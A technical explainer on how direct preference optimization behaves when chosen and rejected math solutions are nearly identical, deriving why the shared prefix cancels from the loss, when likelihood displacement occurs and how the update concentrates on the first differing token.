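# Direct preference optimization on nearly identical correct and incorrect solutions

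## Nearly identical solutions and how DPO compares them

Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts a language model using pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Training widens the gap between the probabilities the model gives them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, presented it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first fits a separate reward model to people's preferences and then trains the language model against that reward. DPO skips the reward model and generates no new text during training.

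The original DPO experiments covered sentiment control, summarization and dialogue. Researchers soon applied the method to arithmetic and logic, where the chosen answer is a correct worked solution and the rejected answer is an incorrect one. The two solutions can be almost word-for-word identical. DPO can meet its objective while the correct solution becomes less probable than it was before training, and there are reasons to suspect that nearly identical pairs are especially prone to this. The strength of those reasons depends partly on where the two solutions differ.

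### Log-probabilities, the reference model and the loss

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a number, a symbol or a fragment of one. At each position it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a whole solution $y$ to a problem $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the problem and on all the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

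$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_k \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $y_k$ is the $k$-th token and $y_{<k}$ is everything before it. Log-probabilities are never positive, and a fall of 1 makes a solution about 2.7 times less likely. The conditioning on $y_{<k}$ is important because the same token in the same position can have different probabilities in two solutions if the text before it differs.

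DPO measures progress against a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning (ordinary training on example answers). Write $y_w$ for the chosen solution and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the letters standing for winner and loser. The margin is how much more the log-probability of the chosen solution has risen since the reference model than that of the rejected solution:

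$$m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The loss for one pair is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. In the derivation by Rafailov and colleagues it sets the cost of drifting away from the reference model. A larger margin always gives a smaller loss. The gradient, which tells the training procedure how to change the parameters, is

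$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[g_w - g_l\big]$$

where $g_w$ is the gradient of the chosen solution's log-probability and $g_l$ is the gradient of the rejected solution's.

Training steps go against the gradient and therefore in the direction of the bracket, towards whatever raises the chosen log-probability and away from whatever raises the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ weights the pair. It equals one half at the start, when the model and its reference coincide and the margin is zero. It approaches 1 as the margin becomes strongly negative and 0 as the margin grows, so pairs with a large margin gradually stop contributing. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate. For a single pair, though, the bracket alone determines the direction of the step, and the weight changes only its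 size.

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two solutions' log-probabilities, so it can fall even when the correct solution becomes less likely. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training lowers the log-probability of the chosen, correct solution by 2 and that of the rejected solution by 6. The margin is then 4, and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.51, yet the correct solution is about seven times less likely than when training began. The loss would be the same if the chosen log-probability had risen by 2 and the rejected one had fallen by 2.

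### Three boxes of pens

A small example illustrates the parts of a pair. Someone buys three boxes of four pens each and gives away five pens. How many pens are left? The table shows a correct solution and two incorrect copies of it.

| Solution | Text | Tokens that differ from the chosen solution |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 3 × 4 = 12. 12 − 5 = 7. The answer is 7. | – |
| Copy A | 3 × 4 = 14. 12 − 5 = 7. The answer is 7. | 1 of 17 |
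| Copy B | 3 × 4 = 14. 14 − 5 = 9. The answer is 9. | 4 of 17 |

Each number, word, symbol and full stop counts as one token here. Real models split text somewhat differently, which would change the totals slightly but would not affect the argument.

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one solution into the other. It is 1 for copy A and 4 for copy B. Dividing by the solution length of 17 tokens gives normalised distances of about 0.06 and 0.24. Both copies begin with the same four tokens as the chosen solution, "3 × 4 =", which are called the shared prefix. The divergence point is the first token that differs, here the fifth, which is 12 in the chosen solution and 14 in the copies. The remaining twelve tokens are the suffix.

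The two copies differ in the suffix. All twelve of copy A's suffix tokens match the chosen solution. In copy B the mistake carries through, so three of the twelve tokens differ from the chosen solution (the second 14 and both 9s). Copy A therefore shares more tokens with it, and also has the longer stretch of identical text after the error.

Text that appears in both solutions can affect the comparison only if it comes after the error. The opening "3 × 4 =" follows the same problem in both solutions, so the model gives it the same probability in both. The second "12" follows a correct product in the chosen solution but follows "3 × 4 = 14" in copy A, where a competent model may well give it a lower probability. In *Projected Distillation* (2026), a study of training with small edits, tokens before the first edit contributed exactly nothing to the difference in likelihood, while shared tokens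 after an edit accounted for 5 to 6% of it.

Copy A is also peculiar because it contains a false statement and still arrives at the right answer. Someone who had really miscalculated 3 × 4 would more likely have written copy B.

### Where such pairs come from

Rafailov and colleagues described sampling two completions from the reference model and having people say which they preferred. In mathematics, a program can label the completions instead, by comparing each final answer with the known one. *Step-Controlled DPO* (2024) describes an ordinary dataset of this kind, with about 13,000 pairs from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). Solutions with wrong answers were labelled dispreferred, and those with right answers were labelled preferred if they contained no telltale strings such as "error" or "apologies".

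Such a rule would classify copy A as correct, but solutions like it are rare in practice. In a random sample of 87 solutions with correct answers, the same work found errors in only 2 of 369 steps. Sorting by final answer therefore supplies almost no solutions like copy A. The rejected solutions it supplies are ones in which the error reaches the end, as in copy B, along with many that take a different route altogether.

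Deliberately corrupting correct solutions produces nearly identical pairs. *PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024) took correct steps from GSM8K solutions and replaced only the digits, each with a random one. Both steps in a pair shared a prompt containing the problem and the earlier correct steps. DPO on these pairs raised accuracy on the benchmark, so small edits do not always do harm. *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) had the model introduce an error into a correct step by altering around ten tokens. To ensure that the solutions were nearly identical, it kept only pairs whose edit distance fell below a threshold.

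A third way is to branch from an incorrect solution. *MDPO* (2025) finds the step where the solution goes wrong, keeps everything before it, and samples new continuations from that point until one reaches the correct answer. The two solutions share the steps before the error but may have little in common afterwards.

Arithmetic suits this approach because a solution's correctness can depend on very few tokens. A summary is usually still decent after one word changes, but Xu and colleagues point out that changing one number in a calculation breaks the procedure, so even a small model can reliably produce a wrong step when asked. Real mistakes are often just as local. When Xu and colleagues sorted the errors of Qwen2-7B, an open-weight model, about 75% were within a step whose general direction was sound: miscalculations, wrong substitutions and omitted terms.

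Formal logic is similar, in that replacing "for all" with "there exists" alters a single symbol but produces a different claim. *LOGICPO* (2025) built a dataset of about 26,000 examples for preference training, with correct and incorrect translations of word problems into first-order logic, the standard formal language of "all", "some", "and" and "not". Part of its construction relied on whether a translation led to the right verdict, but a wrong translation can also lead to the right verdict, much as in copy A.

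In *Localizing Credit at the Divergence*, Li, Hong and Lan (2026) measured how long the shared prefix is when nobody has engineered it, though they were studying a different training method. They took 512 failed attempts at problems from AIME-25, the 2025 edition of an American mathematics competition, and compared each with a successful attempt by the same model at the same problem. The median shared opening was 58 tokens. They also compared the failed attempts with reference solutions, the worked answers that come with a dataset, and found no shared opening in 87% of cases.

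Both comparisons used the same problems, so the mathematics cannot explain the long shared prefix. It presumably arises because a model tends to restate and set up a problem in much the same way each time, while a reference solution by another author need not begin with the same words. A DPO dataset that pairs textbook solutions with a model's own errors may therefore have almost no shared prefix, while one that pairs two samples from the same model will often have a substantial one.

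The divergence point also varies a lot within a single model. For Qwen3-8B, Li and colleagues report a median of token 28 on problems the model solves more than half the time, token 52 on problems of medium difficulty, and token 84 on problems it solves less than a fifth of the time. In one of their examples, the failed attempt matches the successful one for 311 tokens and then makes a multiplication error.

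Two solutions can share their first 58 tokens without being nearly identical. Li and colleagues put an AIME attempt at roughly 500 tokens, so this median shared opening covers about an eighth of the text, and the two attempts may have little in common after it. Two independent attempts at a competition problem can easily have a long shared prefix and a large edit distance, while Copy A has a small edit distance but a short shared prefix.

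### When the chosen solution becomes less likely

This problem is commonly called likelihood displacement, a term from *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines it as occurring when training lowers the preference loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen answers in the dataset. The same test applies to a single pair, using the log-probability of its chosen answer.

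Probabilities add up to one, so any probability the chosen answer loses goes to other answers. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, as "4 × 3 = 12" would be in the pens problem. They call it catastrophic if those answers are substantially worse, for example a solution that begins "3 × 4 = 13". The loss formula has no term for either of these solutions because it involves only the chosen and rejected texts.

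Pal and colleagues linked the phenomenon to small edit distance in February 2024, in the paper that proposed DPO-Positive, a variant with a penalty that applies when the chosen solution becomes less likely than under the reference model. Later papers summarise this observation differently. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a decrease in the log-probability of the chosen response when the two responses are close, while *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) describes a decrease in accuracy on such data. The two claims differ because a model can lose probability on one wording of a correct solution and still answer just as many problems correctly, if the displacement is benign. For their near-identical pairs, Xu and colleagues worried about the first problem, a collapse in the probability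 of correct solutions, and added a term to the loss to guard against it.

There is also good evidence that displacement can occur without long, overlapping solutions, so small edit distance is at most one cause of it. Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers, which had no shared prefix or suffix. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs, while variants such as lower-case "yes" gained probability. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the tokens that gained probability included "Yes".

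*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report the effect, which it calls probability displacement and describes as a tendency for the probabilities of both answers to go to zero.

Whether a fall in the chosen log-probability is a problem depends on the data. If both answers are middling samples from a model still in training, as was common in early work with human feedback, there may be no strong reason to want the better one to become more likely. Yuan and colleagues single out mathematics because the chosen solutions often come from human demonstrations or a stronger model, so one would want their probability to rise or at least hold steady.

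### What one training step does to both solutions

Yuan and colleagues also supply the most useful piece of mathematics here, a formula for how one step of DPO changes each log-probability. The derivation is short. The gradients $g_w$ and $g_l$ of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities are long lists of numbers, one per parameter, and each gives the direction in which its log-probability rises fastest. With a step size $\eta$, one step on a single pair changes the parameters by

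$$\Delta\theta = C\,(g_w - g_l), \qquad C = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m) > 0$$

For a small step, the change in any log-probability is approximately the inner product of its own gradient with the change in the parameters (the first-order Taylor approximation). So

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\,\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\big)$$

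The squared norm in the first line is the increase in the chosen solution's log-probability from its own gradient. The inner product is the decrease from moving away from the rejected solution, and it is large when the two gradients point the same way. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement. Subtracting the second line from the first gives $C\lVert g_w - g_l\rVert^2$, which is never negative, so to this order the margin cannot shrink. The two log-probabilities can change in three ways consistent with that.

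| Size of the inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ | Chosen solution | Rejected solution |
|---|---|---|
| Below both squared norms | becomes more likely | becomes less likely |
| Above $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, below $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$ | becomes less likely | becomes less likely, by more |
| Above $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$, below $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ | becomes more likely, by more | becomes more likely |

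The inner product of the two solutions' gradients cannot exceed both of their squared norms, so a step cannot both lower the probability of the chosen solution and raise that of the rejected one.

A made-up example with only two parameters illustrates the middle row. Let the gradients be $g_w = (2, 0)$ and $g_l = (3, 1)$. Their squared norms are 4 and 10, and their inner product is 6. The chosen log-probability changes by $(4 - 6)C = -2C$ and the rejected one by $(6 - 10)C = -4C$. The margin grows by $2C$, as DPO requires, but the correct solution becomes less likely.

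It is tempting to conclude that similar solutions have similar gradients, similar gradients have a large inner product, and therefore near-identical pairs damage the correct solution. The formula does not quite say that. Divide through by the norms and the condition for the chosen solution to lose probability becomes

$$\cos(g_w, g_l) > \frac{\lVert g_w\rVert}{\lVert g_l\rVert}$$

where the cosine is 1 for gradients that point in exactly the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. If the cosine is 0.3, the chosen gradient has to be less than a third as long as the rejected gradient before any harm is done. If the cosine is 0.99, being a little over 1% shorter is enough. Similarity makes the outcome delicate, then, and the relative length of the gradients decides which way it tips. With a longer chosen gradient, the same close pair would see both solutions become more likely.

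Yuan and colleagues report that the gradient for the rejected response often has a larger norm than the gradient for the chosen one, which makes both log-probabilities more likely to fall together. But when they trained on a collection of summaries, both log-probabilities tended to rise for Mistral 7B and fall for Llama-3 8B. The margin grew in both cases.

The formula covers one small step on one pair, whereas real training takes thousands of steps and mixes many pairs, each of which also moves the parameters. The formula also does not always give the right sign. In a later experiment with GPT-2 small on short sentiment labels, Yuan and colleagues found that the chosen log-probability fell even though the measured gradients satisfied the condition for it to rise. They suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose there, which seems likely. The gradient condition is therefore more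 useful for understanding the mechanism than for predicting the result of a particular run.

It also compresses a whole pair into a single inner product. The log-probability of a solution is a sum over tokens, so its gradient is too, and the inner product has one term for each pairing of a token in the chosen solution with a token in the rejected one. For the pens solution and copy A, that makes 17 × 17 = 289 terms. Some pair tokens from the common opening, one pairs 12 with 14, and many involve the twelve identical tokens that follow. There is no reason to expect these groups of terms to behave alike.

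## Why the gradient cancels on the shared prefix

DPO gives the shared prefix no direct training signal. Both solutions begin with the same tokens after the same problem, so the prefix contributes equally to their log-probabilities and cancels when the loss subtracts one from the other. The prefix's probability can still change during training, because the model computes it with the same parameters it uses for later tokens.

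### The opening drops out of the loss

Write $s$ for the shared prefix, and $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the rest of the chosen and rejected solutions, from the divergence point onwards. Each log-probability is a sum over tokens, so it splits in two:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(s \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(r_w \mid x, s)$$

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(s \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(r_l \mid x, s)$$

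The first term is identical in both lines. The reference model's log-probabilities split in the same way, so subtracting leaves

$$m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(r_w \mid x, s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r_w \mid x, s)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(r_l \mid x, s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r_l \mid x, s)}$$

The term $\log \pi_\theta(s \mid x)$ cancels for all parameter values, so it is also absent from the gradient at every stage of training and for every choice of $\beta$. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result token by token for the task of extracting facts from text into structured records, where a correct and an incorrect record often differ in only a few tokens. The terms cancel up to the first position where the tokens differ or one of the two answers ends.

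Training code typically runs the two solutions through the model as separate sequences, each with its own copy of the prefix logits. The gradient at each copy is generally not zero, but both copies depend on the same parameters, and their contributions to the parameter gradient are equal and opposite. This is consistent with the usual account of DPO, which is right for each solution taken separately. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for instance, says that every token gets a gradient, with chosen tokens going up and rejected tokens going down.

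The cancellation also prevents DPO from directly reinforcing correct steps in the shared prefix. Suppose a model starts the pens problem with "3 × 4" only 30% of the time and otherwise adds the two numbers. A pair in which both solutions begin "3 × 4 =" does not directly raise that probability, even though the correct solution depends on multiplying. Fodeh and colleagues note that if supervised fine-tuning left the model unsure of a correct token before the divergence point, DPO offers no direct signal to fix it. Their own loss adds a term for low-probability tokens in the chosen answer, including those in the prefix. In mathematics, a pair that branches late therefore trains the calculation at the branch and leaves the choice of method mostly unchanged.

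### Putting the prefix in the prompt, or masking it

The last formula for $m$ is also the margin of a pair whose prompt is the problem followed by $s$ and whose answers are $r_w$ and $r_l$. The two pairs have the same loss and gradient, so moving shared steps into the prompt doesn't change DPO training as long as the text after them stays the same. Step-DPO puts the shared correct steps in the prompt and contrasts one correct and one incorrect next step. If it does better than DPO on the full solutions, the improvement must come from another difference, such as discarding the text after the error or using different pairs.

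The same goes for masking the prefix, which means leaving its tokens out of the loss. In *Marco-o1 v2*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) masked the common prefix of each pair because they believed overlapping tokens degrade DPO. They were training Llama-3.1-8B on solutions from a search tree, where paths share their early steps. Adding the mask to their best recipe so far raised accuracy from 48.6% to 51.0% on MATH and from 8.6% to 12.6% on Blocksworld, a planning task, but lowered it from 10.0% to 8.0% on AIME.

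The mask should have had no effect in plain DPO or in the variant they used, which allows for mislabelled pairs but still depends only on the margin. However, the recipe also included a supervised term on the chosen solution, and the shared prefix does not cancel in that term. If the mask covered that term too, it removed the only direct training signal for the prefix. Otherwise the differences are probably noise, since 2.4 points on the 500 MATH problems is 12 problems.

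A harsher mask did make a difference in *TD-DPO* (2026), a study of sycophancy in dialogue about autism intervention. Giving zero weight to every token the two answers shared, in both answers, lowered the sycophancy score from 92.31 to 87.91 (higher is better) and made the outputs longer and more repetitive. But the mask also covered matching tokens after the divergence point, whose gradients need not cancel, and the baseline loss already weighted shared and differing tokens separately. The result is therefore not evidence that ordinary DPO learns anything directly from an identical opening.

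### How the prefix moves anyway

The absence of a direct signal would settle the matter if each token had its own parameters. Call the gradient of the prefix's log-probability $p$, and the gradients for the rest of the chosen and rejected solutions $a$ and $b$. The full gradients are then $g_w = p + a$ and $g_l = p + b$, and a DPO step moves the parameters by $C(a - b)$. The prefix gradient does not appear in the step, but the step can still change the prefix:

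$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(s \mid x) \approx C\,\langle p,\, a - b\rangle$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\,\langle p,\, a - b\rangle + C\,\langle a,\, a - b\rangle$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\,\langle p,\, a - b\rangle + C\,\langle b,\, a - b\rangle$$

The inner product $\langle p, a-b\rangle$ is the sum of the cross-terms between prefix tokens and later tokens. It is the same in the second and third lines because both solutions contain the prefix. It can therefore raise or lower both solutions' log-probabilities by the same amount without affecting, to this order, how much the margin grows.

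A long shared prefix adds $\lVert p\rVert^2$ to the inner product of $g_w$ and $g_l$ and to both of their squared norms, which tends to make the two gradients look more similar. That part of the similarity is harmless because $p$ cancels when the step subtracts $g_l$ from $g_w$.

In their main analysis of near-identical pairs, Yuan and colleagues treat the logits at each position as independent parameters, so the cross-terms are zero and the probability of the shared prefix does not change. If the two solutions differ only in the last token, DPO then raises the probability of the chosen solution and lowers that of the rejected one, as intended. In an appendix, they let positions share parameters, which makes the cross-terms reappear. The probabilities of the two solutions can then both rise or both fall, even if only the last token differs.

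The simplest model with shared parameters is one in which only the final layer is trainable. At position $i$ the earlier layers supply a fixed list of numbers $h_i$, called the hidden state, and the logit of each token in the vocabulary is the inner product of $h_i$ with that token's own vector. Take two solutions of length $L$ that end in 12 and 14 and are otherwise the same. One DPO step adds a multiple of $h_L$ to the vector for 12 and subtracts the same amount from the vector for 14. This changes the logits of 12 and 14 at every position whose hidden state overlaps with $h_L$, including those in the prefix. For a prefix token $s_i$ the result is

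$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_{<i}) \approx C\,\langle h_i, h_L\rangle\,\big([s_i = 12] - [s_i = 14] - \pi_i(12) + \pi_i(14)\big)$$

where a square bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i(12)$ is the probability of 12 at position $i$. If the hidden states point in broadly similar directions, the first inner product is positive. An earlier 12 in the prefix then gains probability and an earlier 14 loses it. Any other prefix token loses a little if 12 was a likelier alternative than 14 at that position, because 12 has now become a stronger competitor.

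At the last position, the chosen token gains $C\lVert h_L\rVert^2(1 - \pi_L(12) + \pi_L(14))$ and the rejected token loses $C\lVert h_L\rVert^2(1 + \pi_L(12) - \pi_L(14))$. When 12 and 14 start out equally likely, both amounts are $C\lVert h_L\rVert^2$. The prefix then has to lose more than this for both solutions to become less likely, or gain more than this for both to become more likely.

As an invented example, let $\lVert h_L\rVert^2 = 1$, and let 12 and 14 have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 at the last position.

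| Prefix | Change in prefix | Change in chosen solution | Change in rejected solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states unrelated to the last one | 0 | +0.5C | −1.5C |
| 100 tokens, each losing 0.006C to the likelier 12 | −0.6C | −0.1C | −2.1C |
| Contains 12 four times, each gaining 0.4C | +1.6C | +2.1C | +0.1C |

The margin grows by $2C$ in every row. The sum has one term per prefix token, so it can grow with the length of the prefix until it passes the threshold, though terms of opposite sign will partly cancel. The middle row also assumes a fairly large effect. A loss of $0.006C$ per token requires 12 to be a noticeably likelier continuation than 14 at a hundred earlier positions, and in ordinary text both numbers would usually have almost no probability. Large cross-terms are more plausible in worked arithmetic, which repeats the same few numbers. In a real network the earlier layers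 also train, which adds cross-terms that this small model leaves out.

Putting the prefix in the prompt does not prevent any of this, because the parameters move in the same way. It does change the training log, so the same update can appear to make the chosen answer either less or more likely. In the middle row, a log of the full chosen solution would show a fall of 0.1C, which would count as likelihood displacement, while a log of the answer after a prompt containing the prefix would show a rise of 0.5C.

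### Conditions for exact cancellation

The prefixes have to match as tokens, not just as text. Some tokenizers treat 12 as one token and others as a 1 followed by a 2. In the pens problem, the shared prefix ends at the equals sign if each number is one token. If each digit is its own token, the prefix also includes the 1, and the solutions diverge at the second digit. A prefix moved into the prompt has to end at a token boundary, because tokenizing the two halves separately can change the tokens on either side of the cut.

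The gradients on a token cancel only if everything before it matches too. If one solution opens with an extra "So", the shared prefix has length zero even if the next 200 words are identical. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, makes the cancellation only approximate because the two copies of the prefix pass through slightly different networks.

The last condition is that a token has the same weight in both solutions. Ordinary DPO meets it because, as *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out, it multiplies every token's contribution by the same $\beta$. Different tokens can have different weights. Fodeh and colleagues describe an optional version of their loss that gives labels more weight than punctuation, and an identical opening still cancels in that version if each of its tokens has the same weight in both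 solutions.

Length normalisation breaks this condition. It divides each solution's log-probability by its number of tokens, so that long solutions do not dominate, and SimPO, a well-known variant of DPO, works this way. With lengths $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$, the prefix contributes

$$\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|} - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s \mid x)$$

to the direction of the step. This residue is zero for the pens solutions, which all have 17 tokens. If the chosen solution has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 125, each prefix token keeps a net weight of 0.01 − 0.008 = 0.002 and the step pushes it upwards. With the lengths reversed, the step pushes the correct opening down. A length-normalised loss can therefore directly punish a correct opening simply because the correct solution is longer.

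Moving the prefix into the prompt does change a loss of this kind, because the residue disappears and the divisors shrink. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes the second effect in a reinforcement learning method, where masking a shared prefix increases the weight on each remaining token. In the example above, removing an 80-token prefix leaves 20 tokens in the chosen solution and 45 in the rejected one. The weight per token rises from 0.01 to 0.05 in the chosen solution but only from 0.008 to about 0.022 in the rejected one.

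Some methods deliberately break the symmetry. *Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) scores every step with a separate model, then gives more weight to high-scoring steps in the chosen solution and to low-scoring steps in the rejected one. Suppose the two solutions have two steps each and share the first, which scores 0.9. The second step scores 0.9 in the chosen solution and 0.1 in the rejected one. With the method's temperature parameter set to 1, the shared step has weight 0.5 on the chosen side and about 0.31 on the rejected side, and the difference of about 0.19 pushes its probability up.

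*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) leaves the chosen tokens at full weight and reduces the weight of each rejected token according to how closely its gradient aligns with those of chosen answers. The formula keeps the rejected weights between about 0.27 and 0.73. A shared prefix token therefore always keeps between about 27% and 73% of the normal upward push, so on an identical opening the method acts like ordinary training on correct text.

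### Correct early steps in a rejected solution

Many papers on mathematical reasoning argue that DPO penalizes correct steps, because a rejected solution may contain several before its error, and lowering the probability of the whole solution lowers theirs too. Xu, Mao and colleagues attribute this argument to Step-DPO. *MDPO* uses it to explain why DPO brings only marginal gains in mathematics, and *Step-Controlled DPO* gives it as a reason to leave shared steps out of the loss.

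When the chosen and rejected solutions begin with identical tokens, the DPO loss has no direct effect on the probability of that prefix. The rejected solution contributes a gradient that lowers it, but the chosen solution contributes an equal gradient that raises it, so the two cancel. The argument that the loss penalizes the shared prefix is therefore wrong in this case. The prefix's probability can fall only through cross-terms, which are the effects of training on the later tokens where the solutions differ, and these can just as well raise it.

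The argument is right for solutions written independently. Suppose the chosen solution begins "3 × 4 = 12" and the rejected one begins "There are 12 pens in total" before getting the subtraction wrong. The rejected opening is correct, but its tokens have no counterpart in the chosen solution, so DPO directly pushes down the probability of all of them. Raising the probability of one correct statement of the total may also raise that of the other, which would soften the effect, but the two pushes need not balance. This case is common in datasets that pair reference solutions with a model's own errors, since the two seldom open with the same tokens.

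## How the update concentrates on the first differing token

The shared prefix cancels out of the DPO loss, so the loss acts directly only from the first differing token onward. That token is the only differing position where both solutions still have the same context, so DPO raises the logit of the correct token and lowers the logit of the wrong token by the same amount there, however likely the two tokens already are.

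### The gradient at the divergence point

In the pens problem, the chosen solution and copy A both begin "3 × 4 =", and the model computes the same logits for the next token in both. Write $z$ for this list of logits and $q$ for the probabilities that the softmax produces from it. Let $e_w$ be a list with a 1 at the correct token and 0 everywhere else, and $e_l$ the same for the wrong token. The log-probability of a token is its logit minus a normalising term that depends on all the logits, so the gradients are

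$$\nabla_z \log q_w = e_w - q, \qquad \nabla_z \log q_l = e_l - q$$

The $-q$ comes from the normalising term. It is identical in both gradients because the context is identical, and it cancels when DPO subtracts one from the other:

$$\nabla_z \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,(e_w - e_l)$$

Suppose the model assigns probability 0.7 to 12, 0.2 to 14 and 0.1 to 13. The table shows how much each solution contributes to the update of each logit, omitting the common factor $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$.

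| Token | Probability | Push from the chosen solution | Push from the rejected solution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.7 | +0.3 | +0.7 | +1 |
| 14 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1 |
| 13 | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |

The chosen solution's column shows the update from ordinary supervised training. Its push on 12 is 0.3 here and shrinks to zero as the probability of 12 approaches 1. In DPO, the rejected solution adds the remainder, so the total push stays at 1. Only the weight $\sigma(-\beta m)$ can reduce this total, and the weight depends on how far the margin has grown relative to the reference model.

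The initial gradient on each of the two logits is the same whether the model starts by giving 12 a probability of 0.99 or 0.3. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* states that there is little gradient if the model already gives the chosen answer a high probability, which is true of the chosen answer's own gradient but not of the pair's.

The rejected side comes to dominate because the chosen gradient vanishes. In the example above, the rejected gradient has length 1.07 and the chosen gradient 0.37. As the model becomes certain of 12, the first approaches about 1.41 and the second approaches zero. *InfoPO* (2025) instead argues that the rejected side dominates because its gradient becomes extremely large as the probability of the rejected answer approaches zero. It writes the gradient of $\log \pi$ as the gradient of $\pi$ divided by $\pi$, and $1/\pi$ does grow without bound. But with a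 softmax, the gradient of $\pi$ shrinks in proportion to $\pi$, so the quotient stays bounded.

### Twenty-two nats on one token

Under DPO's preference model, $\sigma(\beta m)$ is the probability that the chosen solution is the better one. It starts at 0.5 for every pair. Raising it to 0.9 requires $\beta m = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$, so with the common setting $\beta = 0.1$, the margin $m$ has to reach about 22 nats (units of natural logarithm).

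Copy A differs from the chosen solution in one token. If the identical text after it contributes nothing, that token must supply the whole margin, so the ratio of the probability of 12 to that of 14 has to grow by a factor of $9^{10}$ (about 3.5 billion), from 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 to about 12 billion. The probability of 12 cannot exceed 1, so the probability of 14 has to fall to about $8 \times 10^{-11}$. Nearly all of the change in the log ratio must come from this fall, because raising the probability of 12 from 0.7 to 1 adds only 0.36 nats.

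The next table tracks the two tokens up to that point, assuming that their logits move by equal and opposite amounts and that the logit of 13 does not change. The last two columns give the push on the logit of 12 as a fraction of the initial push, first under DPO and then under supervised training at the same probabilities.

| Margin (nats) | Probability of 12 | Probability of 14 | DPO push remaining | Supervised push remaining |
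|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.0019 | 76% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.000013 | 54% | 0.3% |
| 22 | 0.999998 | 0.00000000008 | 20% | 0.0008% |

At a margin of 5 nats, the model would write 14 about once in 500 attempts. Supervised training would have almost stopped by then, but DPO still applies three-quarters of its initial push. Training through the remaining 17 nats barely changes how often the model gets this multiplication right, but it keeps moving parameters that the model also uses elsewhere.

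The margin measures only change since the reference model, so a model that already favours the correct token needs just as large a change to reach a given preference probability. If 12 began at 0.999 and 14 at 0.0001, a preference probability of 0.9 would require 14 to fall to about $3 \times 10^{-14}$. If the model instead began by favouring the wrong token, with 0.2 for 12 and 0.7 for 14, it would start to favour the correct one after the difference between their log-probabilities shifted by 1.25 nats, when the push would still be at 94% of its initial strength.

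A training run may stop before every pair reaches 0.9, and updates from other pairs may work against this one. But the loss for a single pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so it does not provide a stopping point. The margin needed for 0.9 is about 4.4 nats at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 220 nats at $\beta = 0.01$. A smaller $\beta$ makes each update weaker, but the updates don't fade until the margin is larger.

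### Sharing the margin among more tokens

If 100 tokens differ and contribute equally, each has to contribute only about 0.22 nats. For example, a position contributes this much if the probability of its chosen token rises from 0.70 to 0.78 and that of its rejected token falls from 0.70 to 0.63. The two probabilities can add up to more than one because the tokens have different contexts after the divergence point. These changes are small compared with a fall to $8 \times 10^{-11}$.

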